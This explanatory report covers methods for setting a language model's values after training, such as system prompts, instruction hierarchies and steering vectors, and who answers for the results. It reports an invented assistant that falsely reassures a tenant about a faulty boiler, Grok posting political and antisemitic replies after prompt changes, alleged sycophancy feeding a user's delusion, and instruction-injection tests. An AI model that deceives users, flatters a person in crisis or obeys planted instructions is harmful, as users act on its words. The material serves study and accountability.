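# Setting an AI model's values after training, and who answers for the result

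## How a model's values can be set after training, and what it means to answer for them

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a large amount of writing, and companies then use it to build services that answer questions, draft letters and carry out tasks. Many questions people ask these services, such as whether to take a new job or how to handle a quarrel with a friend, have no single right answer, so any reply puts some priorities ahead of others. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) measured these priorities in 300,000 real conversations with Claude, the company's family of models. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found more than 3,000 distinct values in Claude's replies. "Values" here means patterns in what a model's output favours, refuses or puts first. Whether a model has convictions is a separate question.

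Training gives a model its first values. The firm that trained it, the firms that build services on it and sometimes the people who use it can change those values afterwards. A value setting is a choice about the model's values made after the main training. Methods for making one include system prompts, steering vectors, reward-weighted decoding, adapters and weight interpolation. They act at different points in the computation and require different kinds of access to the model. The person who makes a value setting is often not the person it affects.

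In an invented example, a letting company, which rents out and manages flats, offers its tenants an advice assistant. The company pays to use the model behind the assistant, which another firm trained. Complaints take up staff time, so the company sets the assistant to discourage them. When a tenant writes that the boiler is faulty, the assistant reassures the tenant, who keeps using the boiler and is injured by it.

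### From text to output

Software first splits the tenant's message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms them using the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training, and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The lists a layer produces are its activations. Weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, while activations are new for every text. A tenant with a chat window can't see the weights or the activations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a lay account of research into the inside of neural networks, points out that the person with the computer can see the simulated neurons, the connections between them and which ones activate.

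After the last layer the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the assistant's reply has got as far as "You should", and only three continuations matter: "report" with a score of 2, "wait" with 1 and "relax" with 0. Their probabilities come to about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. A decoding rule then picks one, either by taking the likeliest or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next. An early choice therefore shapes everything after it, since a reply that begins "You should wait" will probably go on to give reasons for waiting.

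A system prompt, which acts at the start of this path, is a set of instructions that the developer or the company running the service places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The letting company might write, "Keep tenants calm and steer them away from formal complaints." The model processes those words along with the tenant's, and they alter the activations and scores that follow. *PromptCD* (2026), a study of prompts that encourage or suppress a behaviour, found that the prompts moved probability towards the wanted words, but the shift often did not show in the finished response. The boiler example shows why. If the prompt raises the score of "wait" from 1 to 1.8, "report" is still ahead at 2, and a rule that always takes the likeliest word will produce the same sentence as before.

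A steering vector is a list of numbers representing a direction, which an operator adds to a model's activations at one or more layers to strengthen or weaken a trait. *Model vs. User* (2026) compares ways of holding a model to a chosen value over long conversations. It treats system prompts as the standard case of steering through the input and added vectors as the standard case of steering through the activations.

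Reward-weighted decoding acts on the final choice of words. It combines the language model's own score with one from a reward model, a separate model that scores how well text meets a chosen standard. If a reward model trained to favour calm tenants adds 2 to the score of "wait", the probability of "wait" rises from 24 to about 71 per cent and the probability of "report" falls to 26. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) explains that the language model itself stays frozen. Some versions apply the reward to each next token, and others search for whole outputs that earn a high reward.

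Adapters and weight interpolation change the weights, the numbers a model uses to compute its output. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that someone trains separately and attaches to the model. The letting company could train one on transcripts in which its staff talked tenants out of complaining. Weight interpolation makes a new model by averaging the weights of two or more related models in chosen proportions, such as 70 per cent of a general assistant and 30 per cent of a version trained for the complaints desk. This averaging usually happens before the tenant starts typing.

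### What training fixes

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous collection of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of writing but has no consistent way of answering. To give it one, developers use preference training, in which they collect examples of better and worse replies and adjust the weights to make the better kind more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model on people's judgements, then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of better and worse replies.

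A trained model's weights contain no written statement of its values that someone could read or edit. Developers sometimes publish the values they intended. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude and is central to Claude's training. Anthropic concedes there that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, and that some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it. Such a document is evidence of what a developer intended, but only testing can show how far the model conforms to it.

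Tracing a trained-in behaviour to its origin requires the training records. In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models together with their training materials, described how the company Goodfire used those materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. An outsider who can only chat with a closed model has no comparable way to do this.

### Why people set values later

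One reason to set a model's values after training is that customers differ. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, object that standard preference training builds one centrally chosen norm into a model and applies it to everyone. They used existing responses to a 57-item questionnaire to score 959 people in the United States on 19 values, then picked 152 profiles as unlike one another as possible. They set models to fit each profile with targeted prompts, alone or together with steering vectors or adapters, rather than training a separate model for each person. The need is common enough to matter. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations, they found that a quarter of the requests for personal advice involved a conflict between values.

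Steering a model at the time of use can also save time and money. *PromptCD* presents it as a way to avoid the burden of retraining, and a company that discovers a bad instruction in a prompt can rewrite it the same afternoon. The saving varies, because some retraining is quick. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training fixes for ten known faults, including deception and flattery, and each training run took about half an hour on a single processor. A training run to fix a known fault in a modest-sized model can therefore be inexpensive, though finding a good method and checking for side effects take further work.

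Lindsey (2026), of the Anthropic team that studies the inside of models, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen and colleagues' best fixes generalised better. They held up on a test kept out of the training process, in audits over several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The two findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues worked on faults that public tests already measure, whereas character is broad and hard to score.

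Values set after training can also generalise poorly, so poor generalisation in training is only a partial argument for setting them later. *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (2025), a tutorial at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, reports that safety steering vectors worked less well on inputs unlike those used to build them. A letting company that tests its setting on questions about parking permits therefore learns little about how the model will handle questions about boilers.

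### The blurred line between training and inference

The ACL tutorial sorts safety methods into those that act in training, those that act at inference, when the trained model is run to produce output, and those that check the output afterwards. Prompts, steering vectors and decoding rules fit easily under inference because they leave the stored weights alone. Adapters and interpolated weights are harder to classify. Somebody has to train an adapter, and attaching it changes the effective weights, but an operator can keep several and choose between them when a request arrives. An operator can also keep several blends of a model and choose which one to serve.

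Researchers draw the line between training and inference in different places. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) classes adapters as inference-time interventions. The ACL tutorial also puts "circuit breakers" under inference, although making one requires training an adapter that diverts the model's activations away from harmful output. The same tutorial describes work on a single direction in the activations that governs whether a model refuses a request. An operator can remove that direction while the model runs, or alter the weights so that the model no longer produces it. Both methods change the behaviour in much the same way, but the change to the weights is saved in the model file and carries over to any copy of it.

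For questions of responsibility, a more useful unit is the running configuration, meaning everything that shapes the output at a given moment, including weights, adapters, prompts, steering, decoding rules and filters. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is what surrounds the model (such as its prompt, memory and tools), and C is the context (including the users, the task and the oversight). They imagine two medical services with identical weights. One passes a question about a drug interaction directly to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A patient would notice the difference, but a test of the weights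 alone could not detect it, nor could it find the letting company's instruction about complaints.

### Developer, deployer and user

The developer is the organisation that trains the model and supplies it to others. The deployer, here the letting company, builds the model into a service and offers it. European Union law often calls the deployer the provider of the AI system. The user, here the tenant, is the person who talks to the service or gives it tasks.

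One organisation may hold more than one of these roles. Anthropic, for example, is both the developer of Claude and the deployer of its own chat service. Other firms can contribute without fitting neatly into any role, for example by training an adapter or a reward model and selling it. What each party can do depends on its access to the model. A deployer that reaches the model over the internet may control little beyond the system prompt, while one that runs a copy on its own machines can use all five methods. The developer decides which kind of access its customers get.

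### Accountability and liability

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a choice to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. The same party often has both duties, but either can exist without the other. The letting company may owe its tenants an explanation for the instruction about complaints even if nobody is harmed. A court or an insurer may make a firm pay for an injury without establishing who wrote the instruction or why.

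An episode from June 2026 shows that a developer can be held to account without a lawsuit. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it disclosed in the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, that it was limiting the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, quotes the passage: "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". The methods Anthropic listed were changes to prompts, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of techniques that includes adapters. These were meant more to limit a capability than to instil a value, but a deployer could use them for either. Researchers and customers objected. Anthropic apologised two days after the release, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible*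 (2026), and later abandoned the practice.

Anthropic had to give reasons, lost trust and changed course without anyone having to prove an injury. A claim for compensation would have required a customer with a loss and a legal rule making Anthropic liable for it. The company kept the same aim for Fable 5.2, released in November. It limited certain AI research capabilities during training and stated that it does not alter related capabilities, such as ordinary machine learning research, while serving the model. It openly routes requests on a small set of topics to an older model.

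### Four questions for every method

Responsibility for a value setting depends on who chose the value, who could foresee its effects, who could see the setting, and who could reverse it. These may be different parties, even for a single setting, and they vary with the method used.

In the boiler case, the choice was divided between the letting company and the developer. The company wanted fewer complaints but did not ask for false reassurance about dangerous equipment, and the developer's training helped determine how the model would apply a general instruction to an emergency. Automation can divide a choice further. In the system that Poole and Jahanbakhsh built, the user fills in the questionnaire, a language model judges which values bear on a given question, and a formula selects the two with the highest combined relevance and importance to that user. The researchers fixed the number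 at two partly because adding more steering vectors diluted the effect of each. The user's questionnaire responses inform the setting, but the user does not choose which values govern any particular answer.

To foresee how an assistant will behave, a deployer has to test its instructions on the model that will run them. Vishwarupe and colleagues tried four prompting set-ups on three leading models and had coders score 180 transcripts without knowing which set-up had produced them. One set-up, designed to help users check the answers, raised one model to the top score for such help but made no difference to another. A deployer therefore cannot rely on test results from a different model. If the developer replaces the model behind the tenants' assistant, an old instruction may have different effects, and the letting company may not think to test it again.

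Customers cannot see a restriction set after training, and its effects look much like an ordinary mistake. The software developer Ready (2026) complained in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that after a bad answer from Fable 5, a customer could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem was insoluble or a hidden restriction had taken effect. Anthropic put the share of developers affected at 0.03 per cent, but customers had no way to find out whether they were among them. Breunig observes that a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even for a good decision, so its confession is poor evidence of sabotage. Customers can also mistake an ordinary error for sabotage. When users accused Fable 5.2 in November 2026 of silently spoiling their work, Breunig found screenshots and hearsay but no full records or repeatable experiments.

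Whoever controls a part of the running configuration can usually reverse the settings in it. The letting company can delete a sentence from its prompt, but if the developer trained the tendency into the model, the company can only try to counteract it or switch suppliers. The tenant can disregard the advice, but only if they have some reason to doubt it. Reversing a setting also changes only future replies, and by the time the company corrects its prompt, the tenant with the faulty boiler has already acted on the last one.

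## System prompts and user instructions

Of the five value settings, a system prompt requires the least skill and access. Anyone who can edit a text field can write one, and many services also let users save their own instructions. The result is harder to predict, because a model usually receives several of these texts at once, from people who want different things.

### How several texts become one input

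A language model reads a single sequence of tokens. Before each reply, software assembles it from the developer's standing instructions, the deployer's system prompt, any saved information about the user, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. If the model has used a tool, such as a web search, the software also adds the result. Markers between the parts show which role supplied each one, and the model learns during training to treat the roles differently.

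The tenants' assistant might receive the developer's general safety rules, then the letting company's instruction, "Keep tenants calm and steer them away from formal complaints", then the tenant's message about the boiler. The model processes all three in the same computation. An operating system can block a guest account from changing an administrator's files, but a language model has no comparable way to enforce priority between the layers of its input. Training can make the model likely to put one layer ahead of another, but can't guarantee it.

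Most writers call the deployer's text the system prompt. OpenAI calls it the "developer message", calls the deployer the "developer", and reserves "system message" for its own instructions.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) and trained it into GPT-3.5. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the original order, with the system message at the top, the user's message below it, and text returned by tools at the bottom, as untrusted input. OpenAI later inserted the deployer's message between the system message and the user's. The ranking was mainly for security. For example, if the system message contains a PIN and an instruction to keep it secret, the model should refuse a user who asks for it. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal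 Conflicts* (2026), Wallace's team trained models to ignore lower-ranked instructions that conflicted with higher-ranked ones and to follow the rest.

Guo and colleagues state the rule formally. Let B_0 be the set of all possible replies. Going down the ranking, let C_i be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role i. Then

B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if that intersection contains at least one reply, and B_i = B_(i−1) otherwise.

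Suppose the letting company allows only replies that leave out the complaints procedure. If a tenant asks for a short answer, the allowed replies narrow to the short ones. If the tenant asks how to complain, no reply can satisfy both the company and the tenant, so the rule drops the tenant's request and the allowed replies stay the same. The formula doesn't measure how much a request matters to the person making it.

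To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues pair a simple high-ranking instruction, such as "Output must be valid JSON" (a data format), with a short program that checks whether a reply obeys it. A second model, without safety guardrails, then writes a lower-ranking message to make the model in training break the rule, and revises it based on the result of each attempt. Reinforcement learning rewards the model in training for replies that pass the check. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure, so the model cannot succeed by refusing everything.

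On GPT-5-Mini this training raised the average score across 16 tests from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. When the deployer and the user conflicted, the model sided with the deployer 95 per cent of the time, up from 83. When OpenAI's system message and the deployer's message conflicted, the score stayed at 86. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71 to 66 per cent. For a tenant, these results are mixed. The training that protects a PIN also makes it harder to talk the assistant out of following the letting company's sentence, and it did not make OpenAI's own instructions more likely to prevail over a deployer's.

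Other teams have altered the model itself. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* describes one method that adds priority information to the numbers representing each token, and another that trains an adapter on the parts of the model that respond to conflicts. The paper's own method changes the training examples. It swaps two conflicting instructions between the system and user roles to make a second example, so the wording alone does not indicate which instruction should take priority.

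Developers who use a language model as the judge in training or testing can end up teaching a model to put user instructions above the system prompt. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that judge models, when comparing two answers, tended to prefer one that followed the user and broke the system prompt. On examples built from an earlier set of such conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. Guo and colleagues' checking programs avoid this error, but only for rules simple enough for a program to check, which excludes rules like "Steer them away from formal complaints."

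### How often models follow the ranking

In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, ran 2,688 scenarios five times each on 32 model set-ups. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt 84.6 per cent of the time on average. When text returned by a tool conflicted with the user's task, they kept to the task 69.6 per cent of the time. The set-ups' overall scores ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 per cent. Without a conflict, the models succeeded in more than 96 per cent of cases, so most of the failures came from the conflict.

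How often models followed the system prompt depended heavily on the type of instruction. They kept to restrictions on topic and stance in 93.8 per cent of conflicts with users, but to a ban on using any tools in only 53.2 per cent. When the system prompt required certain details from a record and the user asked the model to leave them out, models included them 68.7 per cent of the time. The letting company's sentence is closest to a restriction on stance, the type models followed most often.

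Deployers can also improve compliance with an instruction by rewording it. Adding text that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent. When the prompt also dictated the exact wording of the refusal, the average fell to 85.0 per cent. To pass that version, a model had to both follow the rule and use the set refusal, so the drop does not show that models broke the original rule more often.

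These averages include models that barely follow the ranking or reverse it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts over formatting, wording and style. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others an instruction's position made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, usually followed the user, and its activations showed in advance which instruction it would follow. Adding a steering vector raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13.2 to 53.0 per cent. The steering experiment covered one model and four conflicts, and the study does not establish whether conflicts over safety work in the same way.

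McCauley and colleagues tested strong models such as GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer ones have since overtaken. They gave each model only one user message per scenario, whereas a worried tenant may write ten. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks in which models followed instructions less well as the text grew longer and the instructions more complex. Deployers therefore need to run tests as long as their customers' conversations. The paper also cites evidence that models respond more to claims of authority or expertise than to formal markers of rank.

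### OpenAI's Model Spec

The ranking determines which instruction takes priority, but a developer must also decide what each party may ask for. OpenAI publishes its decisions in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, announced a new edition built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's reason was that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions do not address.

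Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the division of authority. OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Deployers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within what deployers leave open. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that neither deployers nor users can override certain rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the old and judged the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The Spec is still the only source of these top-level rules. Below them are principles that a user can override by saying so, and weak defaults that context alone can override. One principle moved to a lower level of authority, so a user can now override the model's duty to control and communicate the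 side effects of its actions.

The Spec lets deployers and users set some of a model's values if they do so openly. By default, the model should approach questions objectively. It may adopt a particular perspective if a deployer or user explicitly asks for one, but not because it guesses that the person would like to hear it.

The new edition also gives more space to the spirit of an instruction. Mowshowitz quotes a passage that says GPT should consider how a person might respond to "relevant information, overlooked consequences", while leaving the decision to that person. The same approach applies to instructions from deployers. A manager who wrote "steer them away from formal complaints" presumably had deposit disputes in mind, and would not want the instruction to keep a tenant using a dangerous boiler. On this reading, an assistant that follows the Spec should warn the tenant.

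That protection depends on the model's judgement in the moment. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they give little guidance on hard cases. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies less on interpretation here. Claude should point users to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk, whatever a deployer instructs. OpenAI, like Anthropic, concedes that its document describes intended behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its models in service "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

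### "Position is Power"

A system prompt can contain facts about the user as well as instructions. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, studied whether such facts have a different effect there than in the user's message. They tested a larger and a smaller commercial model from each of three companies: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash-8B. They drew up 50 demographic descriptors, such as "Christian", "socialist" and "union leader", from the categories of sensitive data in European privacy law.

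Each model was tested under five conditions. In one, it received no information about the user. In another, the system prompt stated the user's identity, and in a third, the user's message stated it. In the remaining two, either the system prompt or the user's message only hinted at the identity through the user's tastes, habits and values.

In the first experiment the models wrote 200-word descriptions of all 50 groups for each of the 50 audiences, or 2,500 descriptions for each model and placement. A separate program scored how negative each description was. For every described group j, Neumann and colleagues took the gap between the harshest and mildest treatment across audiences i,

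B_j = max_i s_ij − min_i s_ij,

where s_ij is the negativity of the description of group j written for audience i. If centrists scored 0.6 when the model wrote for socialists and 0.1 when it wrote for liberals, and every other audience fell in between, the gap would be 0.5. The researchers averaged the gaps over all the groups and subtracted the user-message average from the system-prompt average. A positive result means that the descriptions varied more with the audience when the identity stood in the system prompt.

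| Model | System prompt minus user message, identity stated openly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.003 |
| GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |

Five of the six models showed a larger gap with the system prompt, and each company's larger model showed a larger difference than its smaller one. Hints had weaker effects in the Claude and Gemini models, such as 0.166 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and slightly below zero for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand". When the user's message gave the same identity, the model described them neutrally as people who draw on both left and right.

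The second experiment used 40 scenarios in eight fields, including health care, disaster response and financial services. In each, the model ranked four cases by priority for a scarce resource. Neumann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ. When there are no ties, τ is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. In an organ transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. One of the six pairs is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

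In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, openly stated identities moved the rankings further from the no-information baseline when they were in the system prompt than when they were in the user's message. With hints, the smaller models showed the same pattern more weakly, while in the larger models the user's message had the greater effect. The identity was that of the person asking, and the four cases stayed the same, so a changed ranking shows that the advice depended on who was asking, which is a different fault from ranking members of a group lower.

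The two conditions differed in wording as well as position, which weakens the title's claim about position. The system prompt read "You are talking to" the persona and then told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message said only "I am" the persona. The extra instruction encourages the slanted descriptions that the researchers found. It may also explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro answered the transplant question in an imitation of African American speech when the identity was in the system prompt. The experiment shows that a plausible system prompt can make a model's treatment of people vary much more than a user's plain statement does, but not how much of that comes from position.

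Neumann and colleagues also note that their categories simplify people's identities, that their scoring program has its own biases, and that they had no access to the companies' hidden instructions. The error bars in their charts show variation between groups, not statistical significance. The models date from 2024, so the results do not describe models sold now.

### Who can see the whole input

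Neumann and colleagues also argue that no single party may be able to see all the instructions. The developer writes a base prompt, a deployer adds to it, a firm that builds on the deployer's product may add more, and each sees only its own contribution. Users see none of these layers. Asking the model helps little, because some prompts forbid disclosure. Microsoft suggested wording to its customers that tells the model to decline to reveal its rules because they are "confidential and permanent". If a service starts to treat some customers badly, a firm in the chain can't tell whether the cause is its own text, someone else's or the combination.

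This conclusion comes from an analysis of how the industry is organised, and the experiments did not test it. It also needs a technical qualification, because whoever runs the model must hold the assembled input, at least while it produces a reply, and could log it. A deployer that runs a model on its own machines can read every layer of the input. So when a party cannot see the whole input, the reason is usually contracts, privacy promises and decisions about what to keep.

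Even a company that controls every layer can lose track of what its system prompt says. xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that also replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the reply bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said broke its internal policies. xAI did not name the person or quote the text. It said the change had bypassed its review process, and it promised checks to stop employees from altering the prompt without review. That promise suggests that an insider made the change. xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and announced a round-the-clock monitoring team.

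On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. xAI apologised on 12 July and traced the cause to a software update made late the evening before the posts, which had restored retired instructions to the bot's prompt for 16 hours. xAI removed lines from the prompt, reran the bot and found three that had contributed. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", the second to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said that the underlying language model was not the cause. It blamed the update without naming anyone, removed the old code and said that it would publish the new prompt.

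A log of edits to the prompt file might have revealed the May change. The damaging text in July came in through an update to other code, so a reviewer watching only the prompt file could have missed it. Publishing prompts, whether voluntarily or under a disclosure rule, leaves the same gap, because the public file shows the prompt a company says it uses, which may differ from what its servers assemble when someone uses the model.

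### The user's layer

Users can set values too. ChatGPT lets people describe their interests, values and preferences in custom instructions, which the software adds to later conversations. Memory features store facts from earlier chats, often without the user writing any instructions. Under OpenAI's new Spec, models should use this context to understand what people want, without letting it override the details of a request. Mowshowitz notes that they should work it in silently or naturally where possible. This makes conversations smoother, but users may not notice when an old memory has shaped an answer.

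An instruction can keep affecting a tool's output long after the user has forgotten it. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI research tool to return only peer-reviewed work. As more of the useful material in the field came out in other forms, the rule kept filtering it out for months. No error appeared, since the only symptom was missing papers. Illingworth found the instruction by reading the memory file, and reports that asking the tool to describe its own rules would not have revealed it.

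Brinsa's *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow* describes a pending lawsuit over much graver harm, which Michael Lines filed against OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026. Lines told GPT-4o about having bipolar disorder, named the medication and mentioned worrying about "a crazy delusion". The complaint alleges that over the following weeks the model encouraged the belief that Lines was Jesus, and that the exchanges contributed to a suicide attempt, which Lines survived. It also alleges that ChatGPT's memory was a psychiatric profile that the product used to create intimacy when it should have recognised a crisis. OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing but had not answered the specific allegations.

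Even if the allegations are true, it is unclear which part of the running configuration caused the harm. Saved memories, the text of the current chat and a trained tendency to agree could all have contributed. OpenAI admitted that an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model too agreeable, but Brinsa points out that the worst exchanges took place in March. To separate the causes, an investigator would need to know which memories the software had placed in the input before each reply.

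Some users write instructions that affect other people. On companion services, a user can describe a character, and the software adds the description to the prompt for everyone who chats with that character. The person who wrote it is a user of the service but does the work of a deployer, and this mix of roles has already come up in lawsuits.

Agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) often load a text file of standing instructions when they start. Coding agents use files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, where a user can put working rules, priorities or a whole persona. The file's rank among the model's instructions depends on where the software inserts it. The same sentence may count as an instruction if the agent loads it at the start, but as untrusted text if the agent finds it in a project's documents. McCauley and colleagues planted untrusted instructions in documents, emails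 and web pages. When these tried to change the language or form of the answer, the models ignored them only about half the time. A stranger's file can therefore set values that neither the user nor the deployer chose.

### The letting company's sentence

Suppose the letting company adds only the sentence about complaints to its assistant. Whoever wrote and approved that sentence at the company chose the aim. The developer chose to train a model that gives a deployer's text priority over a tenant's. It also decided which protections a deployer cannot remove, and the tenant made none of these choices.

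The company was best placed to foresee the injury. Before launch, an employee could have entered twenty typical messages, including one about a faulty boiler, and read the replies. The developer could not have predicted this particular instruction, but it could expect some deployers to write instructions that put their own convenience ahead of their customers' interests. It also had reason to expect the model to follow such instructions, because models reliably keep to restrictions on stance.

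Only the company can be sure of seeing the sentence. The tenant cannot see it. If the developer runs the model, the sentence passes through the developer's machines, but perhaps no one there reads it.

The company can delete the sentence. The developer can end the company's access to the model or strengthen the model's safety behaviour for every customer, which takes longer. A tenant who already suspects the boiler can only add a request such as "Tell me if this could be dangerous". Under the formal ranking rule, the model should honour that request because it does not conflict with an instruction about complaints.

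### The record an auditor needs

An auditor investigating an injury linked to a model's reply needs the full input the software assembled for that reply. The company's saved prompt file is not enough, because code may have added old instructions, memories or documents. Some of that text will be private, so the record needs limits on who may read it and how long the company may keep it.

The record should name the author of each layer and the person who approved it, or the program that inserted it if no person did. It should also give the date and time each text came into and went out of use. Grok's retired instructions were live for only 16 hours, so an auditor who copied the prompt file the following week would not have found them.

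The auditor also needs the order of the layers and the role the software assigned to each, because a model may follow a sentence in the system prompt and ignore the same sentence in a web page. With that record and the same version of the model, the auditor can rerun the tenant's message many times, with and without the company's sentence, and count how often the assistant warns about the boiler.

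## Steering vectors

A steering vector is a list of numbers, usually several thousand, that an operator adds to a model's activations. Nobody can tell what the vector is for by reading the numbers.

### Building a vector and adding it

The operator starts with two sets of example texts, one that shows the wanted trait and one that lacks it. Software runs the model over both sets, records the activations at a chosen layer and averages each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives the steering vector:

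v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻),

where h⁺ stands for the activations from texts with the trait and h⁻ for those without it. When the model later writes a reply, the software replaces the activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + a·v,

and the remaining layers continue from h′. The number a is the strength. In the simplest version the software makes the same addition at every token.

Two numbers per activation are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the letting company wants calmer replies. Two reassuring texts produce the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). Two texts that urge the tenant to act produce (1, 2) and (3, 0), which average (2, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the vector v, which is (3, 1). A tenant then writes about a faulty boiler, and at some point in the reply the activation is (2, 3).

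| Strength a | New activation | Calm score | Warning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 2) | −1 | 3 |
| 0 | (2, 3) | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | (5, 4) | 19 | −1 |
| 2 | (8, 5) | 29 | −3 |

The calm score is the dot product of the activation with v (the products of their matching entries, added together), and it rises by 10 with each unit of the strength a. A negative strength pushes the model towards urging action, and a strength of zero turns the steering off.

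The last column shows how a side effect can arise. Suppose later layers set the strength of a danger warning by subtracting the first number from the second, which is a dot product with w = (−1, 1). Each unit of steering changes this score by v·w = −2, even though nobody meant to change it. In this simplified model, steering leaves the score unchanged only if v and w are at right angles. A real model has many such scores, and its later layers combine them less simply.

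### From activation addition to persona vectors

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to activation addition, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023. In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues formalised the use of contrasting pairs of behaviours in contrastive activation addition.

Anthropic's persona vectors method (2025) automated the collection of examples, so an operator can start from little more than the name of a trait. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reuses and describes the procedure. For a trait such as sycophancy, software generates 20 training questions, five instructions that bring out the trait and five that bring out its opposite. The model answers every question ten times under each instruction, which yields 1,000 answers with the trait and 1,000 without.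 A second language model discards incoherent answers and those that failed to follow the instruction. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two sets of remaining answers.

Researchers have since made steering more selective. Herbster and colleagues measure how far each token's activation already lies along the honesty direction and steer only the tokens that fall below a threshold. They tested this on two models, with 70 billion and 27 billion weights, using a system prompt to instruct each model to deflect questions about its own failure, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. Steering the 70-billion model raised its honesty score to between about 62 and 77 out of 100, depending on the method, with coherence close to 90. Adding the same amount at every token damaged general abilities the most and made the model repeat itself over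 several turns. A party with access to a model's activations can therefore partly overrule the party that wrote its prompt.

### Whether steering works as well as a prompt

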